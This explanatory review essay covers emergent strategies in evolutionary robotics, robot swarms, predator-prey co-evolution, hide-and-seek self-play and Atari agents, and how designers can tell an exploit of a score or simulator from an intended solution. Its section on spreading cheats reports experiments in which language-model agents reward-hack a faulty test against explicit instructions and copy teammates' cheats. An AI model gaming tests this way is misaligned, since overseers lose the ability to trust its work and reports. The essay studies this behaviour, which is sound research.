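
### Droppers and collectors on a slope

Some leafcutter ants divide the work of harvesting a tree. Droppers cut leaf fragments and let them fall, and collectors carry them to the nest. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues tested whether identical robots would evolve this arrangement if the score counted only the objects that reached the nest (*Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, 2015).

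In one simulation, four robots fetched objects from the top of an 8-degree slope. A robot could climb at no more than 1.5 centimetres per second and came down at 23, while a dropped object slid down at 100 centimetres per second and stopped in an area at the bottom called the cache. A robot could therefore avoid the climb by staying at the top and dropping objects, provided that another robot collected them below.

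The algorithm built controllers from if-then rules that could combine three movements (towards a distant light, away from it, or at random) with picking up and dropping objects. Neither the rules nor the score explicitly included a division of labour. In 13 of 22 runs, the final robots retrieved most objects with one robot dropping them and another collecting them. Robots using the best controller retrieved 135 objects in 5,000 seconds. A team of two droppers and two collectors with hand-written controllers retrieved 144, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

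All four robots ran the same rules, and the contents of the cache determined which job each one did. A robot heading uphill became a collector if it met an object in the cache, which it took home. If it met none, it kept climbing and became a dropper. Biologists use the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination through traces left in the surroundings. It also worked in larger groups. One controller collected 103 objects with four robots and 457 with twenty robots in an arena five times as large.

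Ferrante and colleagues had expected a division of labour to help on the slope. They had already tested every mix of hand-written droppers, collectors and all-rounders, and two droppers with two collectors did best. They were surprised that evolution could build this arrangement from scratch, and with identical robots. No run on flat ground produced it, even though the scoring was the same, which is good evidence that the strategy depended on the slope. But the designers had put the slope there and programmed objects to slide down it, so using it was not an exploit and was closer to the hiders' fort building than to box surfing.

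In one run, the robots worked as all-rounders after about 500 generations, divided the labour after about 500 more, and improved that division over the next thousand. New strategies can evidently replace old ones in a clear order without any opponent, so a series of stages like the six in hide-and-seek is not in itself evidence of an arms race. A return to an old strategy would be stronger evidence, since no run in this experiment that had become highly specialised ever went back to all-rounders.

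### Three robots in a line

Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, gave three identical robots the task of travelling together using only four infrared sensors each. Each sensor emits a beam and measures how much light comes back, which allows it to detect another robot up to about 18 centimetres away. It also picks up other robots' beams directly, from as far as 30 centimetres, and its reading doesn't distinguish a beam from a reflection, so the robots' sensors interfere with one another.

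The score for a trial was

P · Σ f · (1 − tanh(s/20)),

where f is the group's progress away from its starting point in one time step, in centimetres, and s is how far the most wayward robot has strayed beyond sensor range. P falls from 1 to 0.5 as the number of collisions rises to 20. If a robot strays by 10 centimetres, progress counts for only 54% of its usual value, and ten collisions take a quarter off the total. The formula contains nothing about formations or which way a robot should face.

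The researchers expected the robots to need different roles, perhaps a leader and two followers. In the best team, the robots formed a line, but the leader drove backwards, facing the robot behind it. All three swung from side to side, so the line looked almost like a snake. They moved at about a sixth of their top speed and kept together almost entirely by sensing each other's beams, using this interference to coordinate.

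Quinn and colleagues removed robots from the line to find out what each one contributed. Without the rear robot, the other two stayed face to face and stopped travelling. When the researchers put it back, the group moved off again. When they instead placed it at the leader's end of the line, the group set off in the opposite direction, with the former middle robot leading and the former leader in the middle. A robot's role therefore depended on its place in the line and not on a lasting difference in its memory.

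The roles arise in a similar way. Each robot circles until it senses another, then turns towards whatever its front sensors detect. Two robots that meet head-on hold each other in place. The third then moves towards the back of one of them, which becomes the middle robot. The score would have rewarded any formation that stayed together, so this particular formation came from the robots' interaction and a physical property of their sensors.

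Because the property was real, the strategy also worked on real robots. The best team succeeded in all 100 consecutive trials from random starting positions, so its true failure rate is probably below 3%.

Quinn and colleagues began ten runs and stopped four early because they looked unpromising. The best controller from each of the remaining six averaged between 89.8 and 99.7 out of 100 in simulation. The top three worked on real robots with no apparent loss, although only the best had the full set of trials. The other three, which had averaged 95.0 or less in simulation, did noticeably worse on real robots.

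### Rewarding novelty instead of success

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, compared ordinary evolution with a method that ignores the task score. Novelty search rewards a controller for behaving differently from the others. The program describes each behaviour as a list of numbers, x, and calculates its novelty as

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

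the average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. Gomes and colleagues used the 15 most similar.

In the first task, seven robots had to gather in an arena 3 metres square, although they could sense one another only within 25 centimetres. Ordinary evolution scored them by how close they were to the group's centre at the end. One version of novelty search instead recorded their average distance from the centre every five seconds, and another counted clusters of robots. The researchers ran each method 30 times. When novelty search used both measures, its best scores did not differ significantly from ordinary evolution's.

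Ordinary evolution typically produced robots that drove in wide circles, stopped when they met, and left a cluster after a while if it was small. Novelty search often found that strategy too, but it also produced robots that drove to the walls and used them to find each other. Cockroaches also gather this way, but Gomes and colleagues knew of no earlier report of an evolved swarm that did.

Ordinary evolution has trouble finding this strategy because driving to the walls first spreads the robots out. A half-evolved controller that sends them to the walls but doesn't yet bring them together scores worse than one that lets them wander, so selection tends to discard it. The robots first moved further apart and then gathered with 0.3% of the controllers that ordinary evolution tried, compared with 5.4% of those that novelty search tried.

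Both methods used the same arena and robots, and the wall strategy would have scored highly under either. It was absent from the ordinary runs because of the route the search took, just as the ramp defence never appeared in many hide-and-seek runs on the quadrant map.

In the second task, five robots had to share a charging station with room for one. The score was 0.9 times the fraction of robots still alive at the end, plus 0.1 times their average energy as a fraction of a full battery. Ordinary evolution came close to the maximum in 10 of 30 runs. In another 10, it never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive.

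The energy term helps to explain the failures. A robot starts with 1,000 units of energy and uses 5 per second at rest or 10 at full speed, so without charging it lasts 200 or 100 seconds of a 250-second trial. Every robot dies in both cases, but a swarm that never moves scores 0.04, twice as much as one that moves at full speed until it dies. Some runs got stuck with motionless robots, which are unlikely to find the charging station. In others, one robot found the station and occupied it until the end while the rest died, which earns at least 0.18.

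Gomes and colleagues included the energy term to avoid the bootstrapping problem, because early controllers almost never kept a robot alive. But the term made the score deceptive. This caused the failure, rather than a shortage of energy, since the station could supply twice the energy that five robots use at full speed. In the successful runs, the robots took turns charging. Some left when another robot approached, and others charged until they had enough energy and then waited nearby.

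Novelty search consistently reached high scores when it described a swarm by the number of survivors and their average energy. It did significantly worse when the researchers added the robots' speed and their distance from the station, because swarms that died could now count as novel if they differed in speed or location. So novelty search still depends on the designer's judgement about how to describe behaviour. Combining the novelty score with the task score largely restored performance.

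Both tasks were run only in simulation, with sensors that were not modeled on any particular hardware. The wall strategy might work on real robots, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Rivals within a group

Robots in one group can also become rivals if each has its own score. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten small robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. A robot earned one point for pushing a small token there. Large tokens took at least two robots to push, and each one earned every robot in the group one point.

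If a large token takes as long to push as two small ones, a robot whose help is essential gives up two points to gain one. That is a cost of 1, and the other nine robots gain 9 points between them. Under Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, such help evolves when

r · b > c,

where r is the relatedness between helper and helped, b the benefit to the others and c the cost to the helper. In this example, relatedness has to exceed one ninth. Unrelated robots fall short of that and identical ones are far above it. The actual experiments followed the rule, as *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports: unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, and related ones cooperated on the large tokens at their own expense.

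Each token earned the same number of points in both kinds of group, so the point values alone would not have predicted the robots' behaviour. The behaviour also depended on which robots shared genes with each other.

Relatedness also affected whether robots signaled honestly. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved foraging robots that could produce visual signals. The arena also contained poison that looked the same as the food, according to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*. Communication evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar and selection acted on whole colonies. When selection acted on individuals in colonies of unrelated robots, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies performed worse.

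Even the cooperative colonies did not all arrive at the best solution. They evolved several signalling systems, some more efficient than others, and an established system made it harder for a better one to evolve. For example, if robots have learned to approach a light, a robot that switches its light off at the food can't improve communication until the others change how they respond.

In a later experiment, robots gave information away without any signalling system. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, fitted competing robots with a blue light that the others could see. In the first few generations, they became good at finding food while flashing at random. But robots that found food stayed near it, so even random flashing made the area around the food brighter. Rivals could follow the light,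 and selection soon favoured robots that hid this information.

Surprisingly, the robots never hid their light completely. As fewer robots lit up near food, the light became a worse guide to it, so fewer rivals gained by following the light and a robot lost less by shining. Meanwhile, mutations kept producing robots that shone near food.

In a simple model from genetics, mutations turn a fraction μ of concealing robots into shining ones in each generation, and shining lowers fitness by a fraction s. The share of shining robots then levels off at μ/s. With μ at 1% and s at 10%, one robot in ten shines. If s falls to 2% because hardly any robots still follow the light, half of all robots shine. In the experiment, about 60% of the robots never emitted light near food after some 500 generations, and about 10% did so most of the time, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.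 About a third were strongly attracted to the light, and another third avoided it.

Competition between the robots produced this mixture, which neither the food score nor the lamps explain. It first made revealing the information harmful to a robot, then almost harmless. Hiders could stop locking boxes for a similar reason once the seekers stop surfing.

### Predators and prey

The evolutionary experiments most similar to hide-and-seek evolve two populations against each other. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) simulated a small wheeled robot, the Khepera. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but sensed objects only within 3 or 4 centimetres. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the reverse.

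Each side kept returning to two kinds of strategy.

| | Prey stays still near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| **Predator waits for the prey to come close** | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

No strategy is best against every opponent, so the populations cycled. When predators chase, prey benefit from moving fast. Predators then benefit from waiting, which favors prey that stay still, which in turn favors predators that chase. In the best of ten runs, the prey evolved fast driving in generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again in generations 58 and 98. When the researchers tested the champions of each generation against those of all the others, later champions were no better on average.

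The cycle matches the one theory predicts for circular games, but it also depended on the robots' bodies. In another set of runs, Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and left the win-or-lose score unchanged. Both populations then improved over the generations rather than cycling, because prey that could see a predator coming could refine their escape instead of switching strategies.

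Nolfi and Floreano also ran a control that OpenAI's hide-and-seek study lacks. They took the best prey from each of ten co-evolutionary runs, stopped it from evolving, and evolved new predators from scratch against it. In eight of the ten cases, the new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey did better. In nine of the ten cases, the best of them caught the best prey at least 25% of the time.

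The new predators ran into the bootstrapping problem because the first generation almost never caught anything. Predators that evolved alongside the prey had faced clumsy prey first and better prey later. This is direct evidence that an opponent that improves gradually can lead learners to skills they wouldn't find against one that was expert from the start.

This advantage appeared only after the researchers made the arena larger and more cluttered and changed the sensors. In their three earlier set-ups, evolution against a fixed champion worked well. Even in the difficult one, new prey learned to escape the fixed predators. The result suggests that OpenAI's explanation of the hide-and-seek stages is possible, but testing it would still require running the same control with hiders and seekers.

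### Contests over a cube

Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures had twitched and toppled their way to high scores, also made them compete. In this work from 1994, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If their final distances from the cube were d₁ and d₂, the first creature scored

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂),

and the second received 2 minus that. A creature that ended 1 metre from the cube while its rival was 3 metres away scored 1.5. If it also shoved the rival back to 9 metres, it scored 1.8 without getting any closer itself.

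Some creatures pushed their opponents away. Others covered the cube with their bodies, and several batted it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Sims had deliberately given points for keeping the opponent at a distance, which encouraged obstruction, much as the food reward gave hiders a reason to box in the seekers, but the particular methods came from the bodies and the contests. In some runs, the lead switched between populations many times, and in others one population found a good strategy and the other never caught up.

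Sims also knew that tall creatures might win by falling onto the cube, so he made taller creatures start further back and let each body settle under gravity before the contest began. These precautions made simple falling less effective, but some creatures still reached the cube by falling forward with their limbs stretched out.

He selected the creatures he described from many runs and did not count how often each strategy appeared. The creatures show how varied the strategies evolved under one competitive score can be, but not which strategies are typical. Nobody built the creatures, so their strategies haven't been tested on hardware.

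### Scores that name no task

The predator is scored only on the result. An earlier paper on the same kind of contest, *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, reports that obstacle avoidance, straight driving and visual tracking emerged "without any effort in fitness design". Someone evolving a single robot might have rewarded each skill separately, but in the contest, a predator that hits a wall or loses sight of its prey is already more likely to lose.

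Designers can even leave out the fitness function. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes a simulated world called NoiseWorld, where two robots reproduce whenever they come close together, and a randomly chosen robot dies at each birth. Each robot can emit a signal and receives one from its nearest neighbour.

Selection still occurs because more frequent births shorten each robot's life. In a population of 100, a birth at every time step gives each robot a 1% chance of dying per step, so it lives for 100 steps on average. If births are ten times rarer, it lives for 1,000 steps on average. As the population gets better at meeting, each robot therefore has less time to find a partner, and lineages that are slow to find one disappear.

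NoiseWorld has no written goal, but its rule for reproduction favours robots that find each other, and signals can help them do so. Since there is no score, it makes little sense to ask whether a surprising strategy came from it. A designer who dislikes the result has to change the rules of birth and death, which are part of the environment. This is an extreme case of the difficulty with box surfing, where the reward and the rules of the world together specify the task.

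Rules about who learns from whom can have a similar effect. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots in such systems may give up some of their own chance of survival to help those they share information with. As with the tokens, a designer who looked only at what each robot gains for itself would not expect this.

### From simulation to real robots

Evolution in simulation can produce controllers that depend on errors in the simulator. To prevent this, Quinn and colleagues used a deliberately rough simulation and varied sensor angles, motor effects, noise levels and other properties from trial to trial, over the whole range they thought possible for their real robots.

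Randomly varying the simulator's settings makes exploits of a narrow fault less rewarding. A trick that gains 50 points under one setting in ten, and nothing under the rest, gains 5 on average, so a strategy that doesn't exploit the fault and always gains 10 does better. Random variation might have stopped Cheney's soft robots from relying on one length of time step. It would have been less useful against box surfing, which depends on a rule about how agents push themselves rather than on the exact value of a mass or measurement.

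Nolfi and Floreano also ran their first predator and prey experiment on real robots, with about the same performance and the same pattern of change over the generations as in simulation. However, some strategies from the simulation never appeared on the robots, because the greater noise of the real world filtered out the brittle ones.

Ferrante and colleagues used a simulator whose controllers had often worked on real robots with little or no change, but they tested their droppers and collectors only in simulation. On a real slope, the objects may cause more trouble than the robots. A block slides down an 8-degree slope only if its coefficient of friction is below about 0.14, which is lower than for most dry materials, though a cylinder on its side could roll. If the objects stopped halfway, dropping them would save much less time, and the division of labour might disappear, as it did on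 flat ground.

Designers can also limit what the search is able to build. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* tests Gianduja, a program that assembles controllers from ready-made behaviours and lets robots broadcast a message. In one of its controllers, a robot that steps on a white patch heads for a light and broadcasts, and any robot that receives the message does the same. The message means "I have found the white patch" to the sender and "go towards the light" to the receiver.

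Across three missions with real robots, Gianduja's controllers performed significantly better than those of two other automatic methods, Chocolate and EvoCom. They also performed better than the other two in what the researchers call pseudo-reality, a second simulation that differs from the one used for the design. Such a test can show, before anyone builds a robot, that a controller relies on peculiarities of the first simulator, but only if the second simulator doesn't share them.

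## The same tasks under different search methods

Case reports can't separate the effect of the task from that of the search method, because both usually differ between reports. Hide-and-seek allows a closer comparison because several groups have rebuilt the game, sped up its training, or tried it with agents that learn differently.

### Rebuilding the game

In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) measured OpenAI's published version of hide-and-seek at only about 6,900 steps per second on a fast desktop processor. They rebuilt the game for three hiders and two seekers in their own engine, Madrona. The rebuilt version reached 1.9 million steps per second while running about 32,000 copies at once on one graphics card.

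At that speed, they estimate, a single card could run the whole 2019 sequence in about a day and a half, and the first forts and ramp use would appear in under four hours. The arithmetic is correct. Simulating the 115 billion steps they allow for would take 17 hours, and simulation took up 54% of the training time in their preliminary tests, so the full run would take 31 hours. But this projection from the engine's speed assumes that agents in Madrona would learn the same things as OpenAI's agents and need the same number of steps to do so.

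That may not hold for the glitches, because Madrona calculates physics differently from MuJoCo. The hiders' trick of forcing a ramp through a wall probably depended on how MuJoCo pushes overlapping bodies apart, so another engine might not allow it, or might have a different fault. Box surfing should still work in Madrona as long as agents can push themselves while off the ground and grip the box beneath them. A full training run there would repeat the experiment and also test the explanation of surfing. If seekers surfed but no ramp went through a wall, that would be good evidence that surfing comes from the rules of movement rather than an error in the contact forces.

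The rerun in *SRL* trained agents but followed them only to the fourth stage. In its larger arena, it measured progress by the number of ramps the hiders locked during the preparation phase, which is a good sign of the fourth stage but can't show whether agents surfed.

### Choosing where practice begins

Ordinary self-play starts every game from the beginning, so agents practise a late situation only if they first reach it. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* illustrates this problem with a chain of rock-paper-scissors rounds. One player scores only by winning every round, and a single draw or loss ends the game. If both players choose at random, that player has a 1 in 59,049 chance of scoring in a ten-round game.

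If training instead starts just before the last round, the player wins a third of the time and soon learns what that position is worth. Reaching that position then becomes the goal of the previous round, which is just as easy to learn, and so on back to the start. The number of games needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, instead of tripling with each extra round.

In hide-and-seek, nobody can say in advance which positions are worth practising. The researchers' program saves positions from earlier games and gives each position s a weight,

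w(s) = α · C(s)² + D(s).

C is the average change in two critics' predictions since the last check, D is the variance between the two predictions, and α sets the balance. One critic predicts the hiders' result. The other predicts the seekers' result, with the sign reversed so that the two predictions should agree. If both predicted +10 for a position at the last check and now predict +30 and +20, the average change is 15 and the variance is 25, so the weight is 250 when α is 1. If both still predict −40, the weight is 0. The program starts most games from positions with high weights and 30% in the ordinary way.

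On the quadrant map, agents trained like this went through all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. Without anyone picking the positions, the program tended to start the hiders inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and the seeker near a wall while it was learning to use the ramp. The reward and the learning algorithm were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the starting positions.

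The experiment can't provide much evidence about exploits, though, because its map has only one box. The hiders need it to block the door, so a seeker has none to surf on.

Kamal and colleagues changed the task too much for a comparison of methods. Their agents could fly and had no use for ramps, so the researchers removed the ramps and counted entering through a window as the "ramp use" stage. Hiders that trained on the full layout from the start were still only running away after 3.3 million steps. Hiders that began with an easier layout and moved up through four levels stayed hidden for longer.

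Chasing, fort building, ramp use and a defence against ramps have reappeared in new software and under a new training schedule. These re-implementations provide no evidence of box surfing beyond OpenAI's own runs.

### Players that keep notes

The players in *AgentGarten*, a technical report from October 2026, learn without any change to their model's weights. The model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already trained for general use. A player is given a first-person picture of the arena but never coordinates. It writes a short Python program to move itself or an object, then looks at the result.

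The agents play five games per round. After each round, the hider and the seeker each review their own programs and pictures, work out what went wrong, and add short files of advice to their own playbook for the next round. Both playbooks start empty.

Hiders built a shelter from movable panels by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. At five games per round, that is about 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million episodes in the 2019 experiment. The abstract describes this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the main text says the figures should not be read as a direct ratio, because OpenAI's 2019 agents started from random weights while GPT-6 Astra already had general knowledge of objects and tools.

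Written reviews could well speed up learning. When a seeker jumps from a ramp and falls short, a review of the pictures can identify the gap between the ramp and the wall, while the reward reflects only that the game went badly. One correction like this may replace thousands of random variations. But the milestones don't show that the playbooks were responsible, since the model might have used a ramp at some point in 50 games without any notes. Researchers could check by erasing the playbook after every round and repeating the run several times.

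Results from four other worlds in the same report show why repeated trials matter. In one world, an agent drives a loader in a quarry and is scored out of 100. With one recorded episode per round, it scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9. The last score may reflect accumulated advice, but the scores varied so much that a fifth episode could easily have gone badly again.

The game is also simpler than OpenAI's. It has one hider and one seeker, so there are no teammates to divide up the work. The hider can't react to an attack, because it finishes preparing before it hands control to the seeker. The evidence is a report by the system's own developer, MirroS, and its collaborators about a single recorded run.

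Prior knowledge is a more serious problem for determining where strategies come from. OpenAI's announcement and press coverage of it had been online for seven years, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included descriptions of hiders building forts and seekers climbing ramps. If so, the agents may have been carrying out a known plan rather than inventing one, although doing that from pictures alone is still hard. Replacing the panels and ramps with objects that need a different solution would help distinguish the two.

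The same doubt would apply to an exploit. If a seeker had surfed on a box, it might have got the idea from an article about box surfing. But the three behaviours that *AgentGarten* highlights all use panels and ramps as the designers intended.

### A bug in Q*bert

Researchers have often used both evolution and reinforcement learning to train programs to play Atari games. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tried a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on eight of these games. In each generation, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, about the size of OpenAI's hide-and-seek policy. Each copy played one game, and a weighted average of the best 50 became the next network.

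In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. One evolved network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug in the game and say they don't know what causes it.

The exploit was unreliable. The researchers tested the final network in 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, and 22 ended with low scores. The other eight raised the average to about 263,000. Two further training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, so the bug appeared in only one of the three runs.

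Another solution exploited the game without using a bug. The agent waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one. It kept repeating this cycle instead of finishing the level.

*SRL* allows a comparison with reinforcement learning because its tests include Q*bert. It trained agents for eight hours at five different scales with Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm OpenAI used for hide-and-seek. The median score of five runs was between about 27,500 and 45,500, depending on the scale, which is higher than the evolution strategy's ordinary results but far below a million.

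The training settings also differed, so these results don't show that evolution finds the bug and reinforcement learning misses it. *SRL* used two common settings that make such tricks less rewarding. It limited the size of each reward, so an event worth 500 points may count no more than one worth 25. It also ended the episode at every lost life, so an agent that lured an enemy off the edge would never be credited with the life it wins back. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't limit rewards, and they deliberately let episodes continue after a death so that strategies could span several lives. A median also hides rare events, and would hardly have moved if one run in five had found the bug.

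There is little evidence of a difference even between two kinds of evolution. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran the newer evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues three times on Q*bert, and its best run averaged 12,775 points. If both strategies were equally likely to find the bug, a single discovery in six runs would still come from the older one half the time.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched the games to compare their evolved players with those trained by reinforcement learning. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the best evolved player opened a hole at one side and sent the ball through it, much as the best players trained by reinforcement learning do. Although the same evolutionary method found a million-point bug in another game, most of its players got stuck in Seaquest. They took their submarine to the bottom and fired left and right until the oxygen ran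 out.

The comparison is weaker still for robot groups. Ferrante, Quinn, Gomes, Baker and their colleagues each used only one of the two methods on their tasks, so none of their studies is a controlled comparison of how often the methods produce exploits.

### From one agent to the rest

The methods also differ in how one agent's discovery spreads. When a seeker in the main hide-and-seek runs surfed successfully, the update changed the network that all the agents shared, so seekers in thousands of parallel games became slightly more likely to surf. Hiders could also use whatever the network learned about moving boxes while seeking.

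In an evolutionary algorithm, a discovery spreads through inheritance. If the algorithm copies whole controllers, descendants receive the trick almost intact, and unrelated lineages keep their own habits until selection removes them. The strategy that found the Q*bert bug blends candidates instead. The copy in place i gets the weight

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / Σⱼ (ln 50.5 − ln j),

where j runs from 1 to 50. The best copy contributes 8.2% of the change and the fiftieth 0.02%. Only the order counts, so a copy that scores a million gets the same weight as one that wins by ten points. A trick that only one copy in 798 has found may fade in the average, even if its score is enormous.

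Agents built on language models can also learn a trick from examples, with no change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking here means passing a task by exploiting a flaw in its grading. Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

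When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record gave agents a working method and a sign that it was allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Both approval and the example therefore matter. Approval can also lead agents to cheat without an example to copy. In a separate result, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

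Cheating spread gradually in larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap reflects the choice of problem rather than the influence of neighbours. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence of cause.

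The habit of cheating depended heavily on the conversation in which the agent had picked it up. Given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat, although a playbook can pass on a technique such as how to place a ramp. A surfing habit in a policy network is harder to clear by starting afresh, because every new game uses the same weights.

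This evidence has several limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a fault that the test's designers had added deliberately. About four fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The agents that cheated also broke an explicit instruction, whereas nobody had told the hide-and-seek agents not to surf.

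### Signals, costs and exploits

The costs below have no common unit, and the entries for exploits are examples rather than rates.

| Method | Signal used | Cost | Diversity | Exploits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in OpenAI's main experiment | Reward at each step, compared with a critic's prediction | About 110 billion steps for six stages | One network for all agents | Box surfing, endless running, ramps through walls, launches off ramps |
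| Self-play with chosen starting positions | The same reward, with critics guiding where games start | Half the experience of ordinary self-play on the quadrant map | The same four stages | No spare box for surfing |
| Evolution strategy of Chrabaszcz and colleagues | The rank of each copy's total score | 400 processors for 10 hours per run | Large differences between runs | The Q*bert bug, luring enemies off the edge |
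| Playbooks in *AgentGarten* | The agent's own pictures and programs, reviewed in words | About 50 games, plus the model's earlier training | Unknown from a single run | None among the highlighted behaviours |
| Shared records in the experiments by Vaid | Teammates' code and its label | No training, and one example can be enough | Different code for the same cheat | Passing a deliberately faulty test |

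A fair test of evolution against reinforcement learning would use the same simulator, network, reward and number of steps for both. People who didn't know which method had produced a game would then judge whether it contained an exploit. If one method led to exploits in 10% of runs and the other in 30%, about 60 runs of each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the speed that Shacklett and colleagues project, 120 full-length runs of hide-and-seek would take one graphics card about six months, or ten cards less than three weeks.

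## What an unexpected strategy shows about an objective

To judge whether a game contains an exploit, people need to know what the designers intended and which part of the design allowed something else. An unexpected strategy can come from the score, the rules about which actions are allowed, or the physics simulation, or it can only be something the designers didn't think of.

Researchers can test each possibility. If the strategy comes from the score, it should disappear when they change the score and train new agents in the same world. If it comes from a rule about what agents can push, grip or enter, forbidding that one action should end it. If it comes from a fault in the physics calculation, shorter time steps or a better treatment of contact should end it. If the designers failed to think of the strategy, there is nothing to repair, and it should survive any change they would regard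 as a correction.

If changing one part of the setup makes a strategy disappear, that part was necessary for the strategy, but other parts may have been necessary too. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over targets that kept reappearing, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Rewarding the agent only for finishing would have stopped this, and removing the lagoon probably would have too. The test shows where a designer can stop a strategy, but deciding which part was at fault also requires knowing what the designer wanted.

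One new training run is rarely enough to show that a change has removed a strategy. The ramp defence appeared in only a quarter of the ordinary quadrant runs in *AutoDIME*. At that rate, researchers would need 11 altered runs without the defence before the probability of its being absent from all of them by chance fell below 5%.

### Four strategies put to the test

The table applies the tests to four strategies. Only the entry on boundary penalties is a result. The others are predictions.

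| Strategy | Change the score | Change the rules of action | Improve the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless running | A penalty for leaving should stop it | Outer walls should stop it | No effect |
| Ramp removal | A penalty for lost objects should discourage it | Ramps that hiders can't move should stop it | Should stop it |
| Trapping the seekers | It appeared with two different boundary penalties and with none | Fixing the seekers to the floor should stop it | No effect |
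| Box surfing | A penalty for riding should stop it | Disabling the push on top of a gripped box should stop it | No effect |

Baker and colleagues came close to testing how the rules affect endless running. With one hider, one seeker and randomly placed walls, agents went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of the same size reached only two, and the hiders ran away behind boxes. The reward formula was the same, so the walls did more than back up the penalty. However, the change removed inner rooms as well as outer walls, and larger teams without walls still reached four stages.

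On the quadrant map, agents lost points for taking an object out of the arena, which should discourage them from removing ramps. Such a penalty does not close any gap in the wall, and agents may still use a gap if they gain more points than they lose.

The trapping of seekers is the best candidate for a failure of imagination. Baker and colleagues tried the food-protection game with a boundary penalty after the preparation phase, with one throughout the game, and with none. Hiders penned in the seekers in all three versions, and the penalty changed only how they did it. Without the penalty, one hider stayed in the pen with the seekers, and with the penalty throughout, hiders used a long box to push the seekers from further away.

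The large fort that the designers expected may have been impossible. The food lay in a square two-thirds as wide as the arena, so a wall around all of it would be 2.7 times as long as one side of the arena. Each of the seven boxes would have to span 38% of that side. The hiders' reward was the negative of the seekers' reward for food, and the pen protected the food, so nothing needed fixing unless the designers objected to pushing helpless opponents.

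### The dispute over box surfing

Baker and colleagues include surfing as the fifth stage in a progression they present as evidence of tool use, but they also list it among the design inaccuracies that agents exploited. Dharna and colleagues call it a simulator bug. They quote OpenAI's explanation that surfing comes from how the agents move, adding "in MuJoCo" in brackets.

That insertion puts the fault in the wrong place. Baker and colleagues, not MuJoCo's developers, decided how the agents move. They defined movement as a force on the agent's body, and a force of that kind really would carry along a box attached to the agent. Calling the exploit a "simulator bug" is fair if "simulator" means the whole hide-and-seek program, but misleading if it means the physics engine. Nobody has published the direct test, which would disable the force whenever an agent stands on a box it is gripping.

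The label matters for the repair. Someone who blames the engine might shorten the time step, and surfing should survive that.

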